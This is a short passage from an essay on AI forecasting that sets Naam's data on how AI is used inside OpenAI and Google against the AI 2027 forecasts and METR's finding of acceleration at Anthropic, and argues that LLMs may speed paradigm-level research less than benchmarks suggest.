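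The short forecasts also need evidence that AI can do research outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares these forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that AI systems there can handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. The length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so he and METR could both be right about different companies or different kinds of work. Searching for a new paradigm is more like the messy work Naam describes than like benchmark tasks, which is a reason to expect LLMs to help with it less than METR's factor of two suggests.
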